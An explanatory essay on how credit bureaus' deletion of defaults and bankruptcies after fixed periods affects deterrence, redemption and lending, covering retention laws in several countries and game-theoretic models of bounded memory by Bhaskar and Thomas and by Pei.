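# The expiry of adverse records and its effect on cooperation

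## What it means for a bad record to expire

Credit bureaus are companies that collect records of how people borrow and repay, and sell them to lenders, landlords and others deciding whether to deal with a stranger. Some of these are adverse records, or flags, which show that a person defaulted, went bankrupt or paid very late. In most countries, bureaus must delete flags after some years. A flag's retention period is how long it stays visible, and its expiry is its removal after a fixed time, regardless of what the person has done since.

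*Removing an outdated bankruptcy from a credit report*, an archived page from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes how a man named Jorge lost an apartment because of a bankruptcy. A bankruptcy can stay on an American credit report for up to ten years. When the ten years were over, Jorge requested his credit report before applying for another apartment and found that the bankruptcy was still on one of his files. He tried several times to have it removed but failed. He then complained to the bureau, and within two weeks he had a letter confirming that the entry was gone.

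Jorge had to complain only because the deletion was overdue. Normally a bankruptcy entry is removed automatically, on a date counted from the filing, according to *How Long Does Bankruptcy Stay on Your Credit Report?*, a page by TransUnion, one of the large credit bureaus. A borrower can therefore know the date years ahead. A landlord who checks the day before that date sees the bankruptcy, but one who checks the day after does not, even though the applicant has the same job and habits. Why should a true and possibly useful fact become unavailable because it has reached a certain age? And what do borrowers and lenders do differently when they know in advance that it will?

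Economists have studied these questions most in credit markets, but the questions also arise elsewhere. *Memory and Markets*, by Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, covers online markets as well as credit, because there too an intermediary collects records about sellers, publishes them and erases them after a time. Designers of AI agents that trade or negotiate with one another face a similar choice about when to erase records, because such agents can log every past dealing.

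A record of defaults gives people a reason not to default if they expect future partners to see it, and it lets those partners take precautions. But it can also shut out people who pose no particular risk. *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (Bos and Nakamura, 2014) describes how this happens in Sweden, where a registered late debt, called an arrear, can keep someone from renting a flat, opening a telephone account or getting a job. Some arrears come from unwillingness to pay, but others come from forgetfulness, an accident or a legal dispute, and an unpaid parking ticket is enough to produce one.

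Even an entry that was fair when it was made may no longer reflect the person's situation. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, points out that many bankruptcies follow an illness, a lost job or a divorce, and that the influence of such events probably fades over the years. Other entries are errors. These should be corrected, but the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, warns that consumers may find corrections time-consuming, complex and perhaps ineffective. Expiry eventually removes the errors that nobody managed to correct, though it is a crude remedy because it removes accurate entries too.

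### Forgiving, forgetting, decay and earned clearance

People who argue about old records often confuse several different ways of getting past them. Bankruptcy adds to the confusion because it "forgives" in a financial sense. The court cancels the debts, but a flag stays on the debtor's credit file for years afterwards. In *Bankruptcy*, the economists Elul and Gottardi (2014) treat forgiving debts and forgetting defaults as separate provisions, and ask whether a society that forgives debts also needs to forget defaults.

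For the purposes of cooperation, forgiving means choosing to cooperate again while still knowing about the past offence. A supplier forgives in this sense if it remembers that a customer never paid for last year's order but ships new goods anyway. Philosophers usually require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* reports a common view that the victim must also lose some resentment, and it classes merely resuming a relationship as reconciliation, which can happen without any change of heart. The behavioural definition is enough for a study of who deals with whom.

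Forgetting an offence means losing access to the information about it, and is not a way of forgiving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the forgiver must still remember the wrong when forgiving it, and L'Hote insists that having remembered it five years ago is not enough. A lender who sees a clean file and approves the loan has therefore not forgiven anything. In most cases that lender had nothing to forgive, since another lender bore the loss, and on a widely held view only the victim of a wrong can forgive it.

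Expiry at a credit bureau is also incomplete, because others may still keep the record. The American rule binds the bureaus, and Musto notes that a card company that lost money in a bankruptcy can apparently keep using its own record of it indefinitely. The court keeps its records too, and *Bankruptcy and Your Credit Report*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of New Mexico, states that these are public and that the court does not control what the bureaus do. Expiry therefore usually hides a bankruptcy only from those who rely on the bureau, including most lenders dealing with someone new.

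Decay is a gradual fall in the weight *w* that a record carries as it ages, where *w* is 1 for a fresh offence and 0 for a record that no longer counts. Under expiry, *w* stays above zero until the retention period ends and then drops to zero in a day. Under pure decay, it might shrink by a fifth each year, to 0.33 after five years and 0.11 after ten, without ever reaching zero. Credit files combine the two. Capital One's *How long does bankruptcy stay on your credit report?*, a lender's guide for customers, says that the effect of a bankruptcy on credit scores may diminish over time but can continue for as long as the entry is there.

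A bad record's weight can decay with age only if someone using the record knows how old it is. In the Swedish system that Bos and Nakamura describe, lenders can see in the file that an arrear exists but not its date. A lender looking only at the file therefore cannot give an old arrear less weight than a new one, but the bureau can when it computes the credit score.

Earned clearance is the removal of a record because of what the person did afterwards. For example, a borrower in the United States can have a student loan default removed from their credit report by completing a formal relief programme such as "rehabilitation", rather than waiting for the legal time limit (Briones, 2025). A bill before the House of Representatives in January 2020 would have applied the same idea to private student loans by removing adverse information about borrowers who went on to show a history of repayment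 (Congressional Record, 2020).

Under expiry or decay, the record of a borrower who has reformed clears on the same schedule as that of one who has merely lacked the opportunity to default again. Earned clearance gives future partners some information about the person, and it gives the person a reason to behave well in the meantime, but it requires a chance to perform. Somebody who owes on an old loan can resume paying it, but somebody whose debts a court has cancelled needs a new lender before there is anything to repay, and the flag deters new lenders.

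### The concepts behind the models

Economists and game theorists analyse these choices with a small set of ideas. The most basic is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both end up worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with two people and two caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must either keep the cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values the cap in hand at 1, the other's cap at 2 and the pair at 3. The payoffs are then:

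| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2 each | Bill 0, Rose 3 |
| Bill keeps | Bill 3, Rose 0 | 1 each |

Whatever Rose does, Bill gains 1 by keeping his cap, and the same holds for Rose. So both keep their caps and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same players face this choice many times, and the threat of losing cooperation in later rounds can make honesty worthwhile. In the usual version, both players see the results of every earlier round. With expiry, they see only a certain number of past rounds, called the history length. A long history can lead to grudge lock-in, where two players keep refusing to cooperate over old offences although both would gain by starting again. Unlike Bill and Rose, borrowers and lenders keep changing partners, so a new lender needs the credit file to learn how the borrower has behaved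 before.

The strength of the threat depends on discounting, which means counting a payoff for less the later it comes. If each round is worth 0.9 of the round before it, a penalty of 1 counts for about 0.35 in today's decision if it arrives in ten rounds, and about 0.12 if it arrives in twenty. The arithmetic is the same if the players are perfectly patient but each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, which is why game theorists call this per-round weight the shadow of the future. The late years of a long retention period therefore add little to deterrence, because a person tempted to cheat today gives them little weight, but they hurt the recorded person as much as any other year when they come.

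Moral hazard arises when a person's hidden choice of effort or honesty depends on the incentives they face. A baker who opens a shop with borrowed money can work hard or put in little effort, and the lender sees only whether the loan is repaid. If the baker expects a default to leave no lasting record, he has less reason to work hard.

Adverse selection concerns hidden quality rather than hidden effort. People differ, and partners cannot tell the good from the bad. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), on the research behind that year's Nobel prize in economics, describes how borrowers with weak prospects, or sellers of poor cars, may drive everyone else out of the market. Suppose ten people each want to borrow 100. Eight always repay, and two repay half the time. A lender who cannot tell them apart expects nine loans in ten to be repaid, so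 to break even it must ask each borrower to pay back about 111. If four of the reliable borrowers find that too expensive and leave, the lender must ask the remaining six for 120 each, and more of the reliable ones may leave.

Pooling means treating people alike because one can no longer distinguish them by their records. Suppose all ten borrowers are still in the market and a flag marks the two unreliable ones. The lender can ask the other eight for 100, but would have to ask the flagged two for 200 or, more likely, would turn them away. Once the flag expires, the lender again asks everyone for 111. The two unreliable borrowers gain a great deal, and each of the other eight pays 11 more.

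Much of the evidence on what deletion does in practice comes from difference-in-differences studies. Such a study takes the change over time in a group affected by some event and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar unaffected group. Musto, for instance, compared past bankrupts in the year their flags disappeared with past bankrupts who kept theirs. If, hypothetically, scores rose by 30 points in the first group and 10 in the second, the method would attribute 20 points to the deletion. It assumes that scores in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption is more plausible because flags are removed on a preset legal schedule, so the date doesn't depend on how the person's life is going that month.

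### Three effects of expiry

The US Congress debated time limits on credit records in 1969 and 1970, and the arguments, which Elul and Gottardi list, have changed little since. Supporters of deletion said that a person under a permanent stigma could never get a fresh start, that old information might be less reliable, and that computers had limited storage, which is less of a problem now. Opponents replied that deletion would discourage people from repaying, make serious bad risks and fraud harder to spot, lead lenders to tighten credit, and force honest borrowers to subsidise dishonest ones.

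Apart from storage, all of these are claims about one of three effects, which fall on different people at different times.

Deterrence is the effect of an expected future penalty on the decision to offend now. It affects everyone who might default, including the many who never will, before they have any record. Expiry shortens the penalty, so people can be expected to take less care. The size of this effect is hard to observe directly, because defaults that were deterred never appear in a record.

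Redemption is the effect of expiry on the person whose record is cleared. Loans and apartments that were out of reach become available. Elul and Gottardi add that a borrower with a restored reputation has something to lose again, and so has a stronger reason to repay. The prospect of expiry therefore increases moral hazard by weakening the incentive to avoid a first default, but expiry itself may reduce it by strengthening the incentive to avoid a second. Only data can show whether cleared borrowers become more careful or borrow more than they can manage. Data on cleared borrowers cannot measure deterrence, though, because they leave out the people who repaid for fear of a flag and so never received one.

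The third effect, the loss of information, falls on everyone else who deals with the pool. Lenders can no longer identify the people who defaulted long ago, and may respond by charging more or lending less to everyone who looks similar on paper, including borrowers who never defaulted. How much those borrowers lose depends on how useful the old record still was for predicting repayment. If it still helped lenders tell good risks from bad, someone else pays for the defaulter's fresh start. But if an eight-year-old default is almost useless for predicting who will repay next year, deleting it costs honest borrowers almost nothing, and the objection about subsidies loses most of its force.

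## How long the law lets defaults and bankruptcies stay on credit files

Nobody can say in general at what age a default stops being useful to lenders, but lawmakers, courts and regulators have had to set time limits, and these vary widely. In the United States, a bankruptcy can stay on a credit file for ten years. In Germany, when a court frees an insolvent person from their remaining debts, credit bureaus must delete the record of that order six months after the court grants it. The rules also differ on when the period starts, which can matter as much as its length.

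| Country | Entry | Retention period | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Bankruptcy | 10 years | Court's order for relief, usually the filing date |
| United States | Debt written off or sent to a collector | 7 years | 180 days after the borrower fell behind |
| United Kingdom | Default | 6 years | Date of default |
| United Kingdom | Bankruptcy | 6 years | Bankruptcy order |
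| Sweden | Arrear | 3 years | Date of the recorded event |
| Germany | Discharge from remaining debts | 6 months | Grant of the discharge |
| Germany | Default reported by a creditor and since paid | 3 years, or 18 months in some cases | Payment |
| China | Arrear | 5 years | Repayment |

### The United States

The American limits date from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and are now in title 15, section 1681c, of the U.S. Code. A bureau may not report a bankruptcy more than ten years after the "order for relief". When a debtor files voluntarily, the filing counts as that order. The period was fourteen years until Congress shortened it in 1978.

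Most other adverse records have a limit of seven years. For a civil judgment, the seven years run from the date of entry, and the judgment can stay longer if the statute of limitations is longer. For a paid tax lien (the government's claim on the property of someone who owed tax), the seven years run from the date of payment. Criminal convictions have no limit.

For an unpaid account, the seven years start 180 days after the borrower falls behind. If a borrower stops paying a credit card on 1 January 2027 and never catches up, and the bank later passes the debt to a collector, the period runs from 30 June 2027 to 30 June 2034. Congress added this starting point in 1996. Without it, a creditor could have delayed the expiry by waiting to call in a collector. Paying the debt doesn't change the date, so the default of a borrower who pays after five years stays on file as long as that of one who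 never pays.

None of these limits applies when someone wants the report for a loan or a life insurance policy of $150,000 or more, or for a job that pays at least $75,000 a year. In 1996 Congress raised those amounts from $50,000 and $20,000, and it has not changed them since, so inflation has brought many ordinary mortgages and salaries within the exceptions. The exceptions would have no effect if the bureaus deleted the old information. Section 1681c restricts what a bureau may put in a report but does not require it to destroy the underlying record.

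Credit bureaus may report both Chapter 7 and Chapter 13 bankruptcies for up to ten years, but the large bureaus normally remove a Chapter 13 case after seven. In a Chapter 13 case, the debtor repays part of the debt over three to five years, whereas Chapter 7 cancels most debts within months.

A much larger removal began in July 2017, when Equifax, Experian and TransUnion took civil judgments and about half of all tax liens off their files. They removed the remaining liens by April 2018. The bureaus had agreed to stricter standards for public records after settling with a group of state attorneys general over errors in credit files. Each entry now needed a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a date of birth, and the bureau had to check court records for updates at least every 90 days. Most judgments and many liens did not meet these standards, while bankruptcies generally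 did and stayed on file. The bureaus removed judgments regardless of age because the problem was unreliable matching.

The rules on medical debt have been less settled. In 2018 Congress barred the national bureaus from reporting a veteran's medical debt during the first year after treatment, and from reporting it at all once the veteran has paid or settled it. In 2022 and 2023 the bureaus voluntarily stopped reporting any consumer's medical collections that were paid, less than a year old or under $500. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule to remove the remaining medical bills from the reports that lenders use. Trade groups sued, the agency sided with them under its new leadership, and a federal court in Texas struck the rule down in July 2025, before it had taken effect. The judge held that the agency had exceeded its powers, because the Fair Credit Reporting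 Act lets bureaus report medical debts if they disguise the provider and the type of treatment. The ruling left the veterans' provisions and the bureaus' voluntary limits in place.

### The United Kingdom and Sweden

British bureaus keep most adverse entries for six years. For an ordinary default, that period is an industry standard, not set by any credit-reporting statute, and it matches the time a creditor in England normally has to sue over an unpaid debt. A bankruptcy also stays on file for six years from the court's order, although the bankrupt person is usually free of the debts after one year. In England and Wales, a debtor who pays a court judgment in full within a month can have it taken off the public register. If the debtor pays later, the entry is only marked as settled and stays until the six years are over.

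Sweden's Credit Information Act of 1973 requires bureaus to remove a private person's arrears after three years. Paying the debt sooner does not bring that date forward. Arrears from a forgotten parking ticket therefore stay on file as long as those of a borrower who refused to pay. In Britain, defaults stay on file for six years.

### Germany

German law also used to set a fixed period. Under the old Federal Data Protection Act, it was three years for defaults that the debtor had since paid, according to *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2505210001*, a submission to the German parliament's lobbying register by SCHUFA, the country's dominant credit bureau. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced those provisions in 2018. It requires companies to keep personal data no longer than necessary but doesn't specify a number of years. The bureaus therefore wrote periods into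 an industry code of conduct, and debtors began to challenge those periods in court.

The first big challenge concerned discharges, by which a German court can cancel whatever a person still owes at the end of a personal insolvency. The public insolvency register shows a discharge for six months, but under the code of conduct the bureaus kept their copies for three years. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that they may not keep the information longer than the register does. It explained that a discharge is supposed to let a person re-enter economic life, yet lenders still count it against them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). The German legislature had decided that after six months the debtor's interests outweigh the public's. The judges left it to a German court to decide whether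 SCHUFA may copy the entry during those six months.

According to Aussiedlerbote's *Schufa score must not be decisive for creditworthiness*, SCHUFA had already cut the period from three years to six months by then, after the Advocate General, an adviser to the court, criticised the practice in March 2023.

The harder question was whether the same reasoning covers people who paid their debts in full, but late. heise online's *Credit data storage* describes the case that brought it to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A man failed to pay three debts on time between 2019 and 2021 and settled them up to 21 months late. SCHUFA kept the entries and told companies that asked about him that the risk of default was "very critical". He sued and lost in Bonn, but on appeal the higher regional court in Cologne awarded him 500 euros. Its judges reasoned that a private bureau should drop an entry once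 the debtor has paid, because the public register of debtors does.

On 18 December 2025 the Federal Court of Justice overturned that judgment. SCHUFA had received the information directly from the creditors, so it was not evading a public register's time limit. *Federal Court of Justice strengthens credit risk management* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, adds that the judges distinguished the rules on discharges, which exist to give debtors a new start, from creditors' reports of defaults, which are meant to help other businesses judge risk.

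The judges pointed to the current code of conduct, approved by the state of Hesse's data protection authority, as a "generally appropriate balance of interests" rather than fixing a retention period themselves. Under this code, a bureau may keep a settled default for three years after payment. The period falls to 18 months if the debtor paid within 100 days of the creditor's report, no further defaults have been reported and the debtor has no adverse entries in public registers. According to *Schulden*, a guide from the German benefits-advice site Gegen Hartz, the code was approved in May 2024, the 18-month rule dates from January 2025, and the rules run until May 2030. The guide gives the example of a man whose mobile phone company reported him in 2023 for an unpaid 1,240 euros. He paid in October 2024, too late for the shorter period, so the entry will stay until October 2027.

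Because the German three-year period starts at payment, that man would have cleared his file sooner by paying sooner. An American debtor has no such incentive. But the German rule is harder on people who could not pay for a long time, since their three years start only when they pay.

The three-year period seems a little less firm than Freshfields suggests when it calls the ruling a "clear safe harbour" for companies. The judges sent the case back to Cologne so that the man could argue that special circumstances justified earlier deletion, and heise online notes that a bureau may owe damages if it kept an entry too long. Still, other courts have quickly followed the ruling's main distinction. OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 23.12.2025* (2025), issued five days after the ruling, applied it to an appeal, and courts in Koblenz and Frankfurt have signalled that they will do the same.

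When a court cancels a person's debts, the record of the discharge can be deleted after six months, while an adverse entry for someone who paid everything late can stay on file for three years. Part of the reason is that a discharge normally comes only after three years of insolvency proceedings, which are public. Counting from when the trouble began, the insolvent person usually waits longer for a clear file than someone who pays promptly after a reminder.

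The factual argument for keeping records for three years is that the risk stays high for that long. A regional court accepted this in LG Nürnberg-Fürth's *Endurteil v. 16.07.2025* (2025), on the ground that statistics show a significantly raised risk of new defaults throughout the period. SCHUFA, which has an obvious interest in the answer, gives a figure in its submission that it describes as externally validated. It says people who settled a default within the past three years are ten times as likely to default as people with no previous default. But this is an average over the whole three years. To defend the third year, a bureau needs the risk for people in their third year, which could be much lower than for those who settled last month.

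In July 2026 German journalists reported that SCHUFA keeps historical data on old loans, seizures and personal insolvencies after the entries have disappeared from people's files. SCHUFA says it stores such data for up to ten years, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Schufa droht Sammelklage wegen umfangreicher Datenspeicherung* (2026). In August the privacy organisation noyb sent the company a cease-and-desist letter, arguing that it merely hides the entries, still processes them to test credit scores for its customers, and leaves them out when people ask for a copy of their data. SCHUFA refused to sign, and noyb has announced that it will sue. SCHUFA says it needs historical data to develop reliable scores and check their quality, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Die Schufa wird verklagt wegen der Speicherung historischer Daten*.

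Keeping old entries matters a great deal for the privacy of the people in the database, but it affects their chances of getting a loan mainly when lenders can see the entries or a score that draws on them. A bureau could use old files to learn how defaulters generally behave and still treat each person whose flag has expired as if they had never had one. The courts now have to decide whether the GDPR allows SCHUFA to do this.

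### One-off erasures

Some governments have also cleared large numbers of flags early. In February 2012 Chile passed Law 20.575, which required bureaus to stop reporting a person's defaults if they totaled less than 2.5 million pesos, then about $5,000. This removed the flags of about 2.8 million people, roughly a fifth of all adults, without requiring them to pay first. The same law barred employers from asking job applicants for their credit records.

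On 22 December 2025, China's central bank announced its own scheme for removing some overdue payments from credit records early, provided the borrower repaid them. *央行发布一次性信用修复政策 个人“免申即享”* (贺) explains that an overdue payment normally stays visible in the bank's credit reporting system for five years. The People's Bank of China's *Q&As on the Notice of the People’s Bank of China* lists the conditions for earlier removal. The overdue payment had to appear in the central bank's database, date from between 1 January 2020 and 31 December 2025, and be no more than 10,000 yuan, which Zhou (2025) converts to $1,420. The borrower had to repay in full by 31 March 2026. The ceiling applied to each overdue amount separately, so a borrower could have several small ones removed.

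Borrowers did not have to apply. Under the People's Bank of China's *中国人民银行关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知* (2025), the notice that set up the scheme, arrears repaid by the end of November 2025 stopped appearing on credit files on 1 January 2026, and those repaid later stopped appearing by the end of the month after repayment. According to 贺, the system replaces the overdue mark with a normal one and sets the overdue amount to zero, so the borrower appears to lenders to have paid on time.

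The dates limit the damage to incentives. After the announcement, people had only nine days to run up new arrears that would qualify, but more than three months to repay old ones. The central bank's Beijing branch reported on progress in April 2026, and GMT8 Press' *In the Beijing area, over one million entities* (2026) gives the number cleared there as more than a million.

South Korea did something similar for larger debts. Borrowers who had fallen behind on up to 50 million won between January 2020 and August 2025 had their records deleted at once if they repaid in full by the end of 2025. Otherwise the consequences can last up to five years after repayment. *소액연체 상환 292만명 ‘신용 사면’* (전, 2026) reports that the regulator counted 2.93 million people cleared, out of about 3.7 million eligible. Of those eligible, 87 per cent of private individuals repaid in time, but only 47 per cent of small-business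 owners did. Individuals' credit scores rose by 29 points on average and business owners' by 45, and 110,000 individuals took out new bank loans. These figures only compare before and after, and some of those people might have got loans anyway.

The regulator also pointed out that the measure reached 413,000 individuals who had missed out on earlier rounds of credit relief. Even if an erasure is called one-off, a borrower who has seen several may reasonably expect another, and so expect a flag to last less than the official five years.

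### The stated reasons, and Posner's objection

Few of the officials behind these rules argued that credit records are useless. In the January 1969 Senate speech introducing the American law, quoted by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the sponsor called credit bureaus "absolutely essential in today's credit economy". Supporters of time limits in Congress invoked the fresh start, which was also the European judges' main reason. In Beijing, according to 贺, deputy governor Zou Lan gave a narrower reason, that the scheme should help people who had owed small sums and repaid them honestly, while the system continued to constrain those with large or unpaid arrears. The central bank's notice also mentions the after-effects of the pandemic and the economic recovery.

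The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made the best-known case against hiding discreditable facts of this kind. In *The Right of Privacy* (1978), he observed that people "sell" themselves to employers, lenders and acquaintances and, like merchants, would rather hide the defects. The law does not let a merchant conceal a fault to get a better price, and Posner saw no good economic reason to give individuals more freedom to conceal facts that others would use in deciding whether to deal with them. Applied to credit, his argument supports the opponents in Congress who said that honest borrowers would end up subsidising dishonest ones.

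One reply is that lenders may overreact to an old bankruptcy, so hiding it leads to better decisions. That is possible, but a lender who turns away good customers loses money, and competitors have a reason to take those customers on. A stronger reply is that the debtor's interest in returning to normal life justifies the burden on others, even though the information is useful. The European judges weighed the interests this way.

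Congress seems to have accepted part of Posner's point but not his conclusion. The law allows a twelve-year-old bankruptcy to appear in a report for a $150,000 loan, an exception that makes sense only if the old record is still useful to the lender. For smaller loans, Congress chose to have lenders and their other customers bear the cost of not knowing about it.

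## Models of deterrence: how long a record must last

Legal retention periods range from six months to ten years. This section covers models of how long a record would need to last if the only aim were to stop people from cheating.

An invented example gives a feel for the answer. A trader earns 1 in every round in which a partner trusts her, and she counts each round as worth 0.9 of the one before. She can cheat a partner once and gain an extra 4. After that she carries a flag for *T* rounds, during which nobody deals with her and she earns nothing. The first lost round costs her 0.9 in today's terms, the next 0.81, and so on, which adds up to 9(1 − 0.9^*T*). She therefore stays honest if

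4 ≤ 9(1 − 0.9^*T*).

Five rounds of exclusion cost her 3.69, which is too little. Six rounds cost her 4.22, so the flag must last six rounds.

The required length rises much faster than the temptation. To deter a gain of 8, the flag must last 21 rounds, and no flag can deter a gain above 9, because even permanent exclusion would make the trader lose only 9. Less patient traders are harder to deter. A trader who values each round at 0.75 of the one before loses only 3 from permanent exclusion, so no record will stop her from taking a gain of 4.

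Records also contain mistakes. Suppose the system wrongly flags an honest trader in 2 per cent of the rounds in which partners trust her. A clean record is then worth less because she will eventually lose it even if she stays honest, and cheating raises her chance of a flag by only 98 percentage points, from 2 per cent to 100. Write *s* for 1 − 0.9^*T*, the share of a clean record's value that a flag destroys. The value *V* of a clean record to an honest trader satisfies *V* = 1 + 0.9*V*(1 − 0.02*s*), and cheating costs her 0.98 × 0.9 × *sV*. With a six-round flag, cheating costs her 3.81, so she would cheat. With a seven-round flag it costs her 4.21, which is enough to deter her.

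The mistakes have made the flag one round longer, and honest traders serve it too. On average each of them trades for 50 rounds and then sits out seven, so she spends about 12 per cent of her time excluded. Longer flags deter more but cost honest traders more:

| Flag lasts | Largest gain it deters | Honest trader's time spent excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 7 rounds | 4.2 | 12% |
| 14 rounds | 6.0 | 22% |
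| 28 rounds | 7.1 | 36% |
| For ever | 7.5 | Eventually all of it |

Making a 28-round flag permanent adds very little deterrence. When flags are never deleted and some are issued by mistake, half of all honest traders lose their clean records within 35 rounds, and fewer than 2 per cent still have one after 200. Eventually every trader has a flag, and there is nobody left to trust.

The example assumes that partners refuse to deal with a flagged trader, but they may not want to refuse.

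### Lenders who would rather not punish

*Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2019) models a large population of borrowers and lenders in which any two people meet only once. A loan benefits both sides if the borrower repays it, but she would gain more by keeping the money, and she occasionally defaults through bad luck. Records of defaults last for *K* periods. A lender turns a borrower away only if he expects her to default on him, not to punish her for defaulting on somebody else.

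Bhaskar and Thomas prove that lending collapses entirely if lenders have complete information about the last *K* periods, including dates, and nothing older.

An earlier draft, Bhaskar and Thomas's *Community Enforcement of Trust* (2018), explains why. Take a borrower whose default will drop off her record next period. If she repays a loan now, her record next period will be clean, and if she defaults, it will show only the new default. The same is true of a borrower who has never defaulted, so she will repay whenever that borrower would, and a lender who can see that her old default is about to expire has good reason to lend to her.

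Because lenders will trust a borrower with one period of exclusion left, exclusion in effect ends one period early. A borrower with two periods left then knows that lenders will trust her next period, so she has as much to lose as a clean borrower, and lenders will trust her now too. The same reasoning applies to a borrower with three periods left, then four, until no exclusion remains. Default then has no consequences, so even borrowers with clean records stop repaying, and lenders stop lending.

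In the trader example, the first step of the argument is enough to destroy deterrence. The seven-round flag was only just long enough to deter her, so if partners start trusting her in the seventh round, the remaining six are too few. Keeping the record for eight rounds, or twenty, doesn't help, because the same argument still applies, only with more steps.

Hiding the date of a default does help. Suppose a lender can see only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last *K* periods. The lender then cannot distinguish borrowers whose records are about to clear from those who have just defaulted. Lending to the recent defaulters is much riskier, because they face a long exclusion whatever they do and another default would add little to it.

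The trader example shows how large the difference can be. A trader in the last round of her flag would lose 4.21 by cheating again, so she would stay honest if somebody trusted her. A trader with one round left after this one would lose only 3.40, and those with more rounds left would lose even less, so only one flagged trader in seven would behave honestly. A partner who cannot tell how many rounds a flagged trader has left will avoid them all, unless an honest deal earns him more than six times what a dishonest one costs him.

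Hiding a record's date from lenders deliberately creates adverse selection, which usually damages markets but here is meant to make lenders cautious. Sweden's undated arrears already work roughly this way, although lenders can partly infer an arrear's age if the bureau's credit score rises noticeably as the arrear gets older.

Hiding the date may not be enough if loans are so profitable that lenders will risk lending to flagged borrowers. One solution is to keep the flag longer than is needed to deter borrowers. In the trader example, only flagged traders with six or fewer rounds left on their flag would behave honestly, however long the flag lasts. A long enough flag therefore makes them a small part of the flagged group. But borrowers who defaulted through bad luck also wait longer for their flags to be removed.

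Bhaskar and Thomas show that the shorter exclusion can survive if lenders make some of these risky loans. Some of the flagged borrowers who get loans default and start their exclusion again. This raises the share of flagged borrowers who are likely to default again, until lending to the group is no longer tempting. Borrowers do as well as they can in this equilibrium, but lenders may earn little because so many borrowers are flagged.

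The draft contains two other remedies. The first is to make borrowers bear a small cost to apply for a loan. The flagged borrowers keenest to apply are then those who intend to default, so lenders have a reason to distrust flagged applicants. The second, stranger remedy gives people with several defaults the same clean label as people with none. Borrowers who still have a bad label then have a strong reason to default again, so lenders avoid them. This works in theory, but it would be hard to justify to a borrower who had defaulted only once.

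Credit markets survive in countries where lenders can see the dates of defaults, despite the collapse in the model. Defaulters there also face debt collectors and courts, and some people repay because they think they should. Bhaskar and Thomas leave out these reasons to repay and say that they are not offering a complete model of consumer credit. They also rule out equilibria in which borrowers are exactly indifferent between repaying and defaulting, on the grounds that a small change in payoffs would destroy them. The collapse depends on this exclusion, which seems reasonable for a large population whose circumstances vary.

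Bhaskar and Thomas find that lenders with unlimited memory can exclude defaulters for a limited time and then lend to them again. The collapse therefore results from deleting records rather than from forgiving defaulters on a schedule.

### When a longer memory makes cheating safer

Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, models a seller who faces a long series of buyers, each of whom buys once. Each buyer can see how many times the seller cheated in the last *K* sales, but not in which ones. Pei compares this to the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that rates firms on summary statistics from the previous 36 months. Some sellers are honest by nature and never cheat. Buyers know that such sellers exist, but cannot tell whether a given seller is one of them or how long that seller has been in business.

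In the version below, a buyer who trusts the seller buys a premium product, and one who doesn't buys the basic model.

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| Seller makes an effort | Seller 1, buyer 1 | Seller −1, buyer 0.75 |
| Seller cheats | Seller 1.5, buyer −0.75 | 0 each |

A buyer who puts the chance of cheating at *p* expects a payoff of (1 − *p*) − 0.75*p* from trusting the seller and 0.75(1 − *p*) from not trusting. She therefore trusts the seller if *p* is at most 0.25, which means the chance of effort is at least 0.75. Pei calls this minimum *x*.

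Suppose buyers believe that a seller who isn't honest by nature cheats exactly once in every *K* sales. A buyer who sees one offence among the last *K* sales knows he is such a seller, but she doesn't know where he is in his cycle, so she puts the chance that he will cheat her at about 1/*K*. She refuses to trust him if *K* is 3 and the chance is a third, but if *K* is 5 and the chance is a fifth, she trusts him even though she knows he has cheated. The seller can then cheat once in every five sales without losing any trust, so he does, and the buyers' belief is correct.

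At *K* = 4 the chance is exactly a quarter and the buyer is indifferent. Under Pei's theorem, that is enough for her to trust the seller. The cutoff is the smallest whole number that is at least 1/(1 − *x*), which is 4 when *x* = 0.75. When buyers can see one, two or three sales, a patient seller makes an effort almost all the time in every equilibrium. When they can see four or more, there are also equilibria in which he cheats regularly. If he cheats once in every four sales, his buyers' average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.56.

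Lengthening a seller's record has two opposite effects. More buyers see each offence and could punish it, but a single offence in a long record is weaker evidence of what the seller will do today. If the record covers the last eight sales, the seller can get away with two offences. As the record lengthens, the share of sales in which he can cheat approaches a quarter.

Short windows work because, in this game, a seller never gains by cheating on a clean record and rebuilding it later. Effort costs him 0.5 when the buyer trusts him and 1 when she doesn't, so if it were worth working to win back wary buyers, it would have been worth more to work for trusting ones and keep the record clean. A strategic seller therefore goes from a clean window to cheating at most once in his career, and a buyer who sees a clean window can be almost certain of good service, even if the window covers only the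 last sale. As a result, a patient seller can always secure nearly 1 per sale by never cheating. When the window is shorter than the cutoff, he would earn less than that after losing his reputation, so he keeps it.

The conclusion depends on some of these assumptions. If effort costs more when buyers trust the seller, he may gain by exploiting a good record and then rebuilding it. Pei reports that in a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, where effort does cost more under trust and buyers see the exact order of past actions, such cycles occur in every equilibrium. If buyers see the order but the costs are as in the table, there is always an equilibrium with constant effort, but there are also bad equilibria if the window is long enough and honest sellers are rare. Small errors in the ratings don't change the cutoff.

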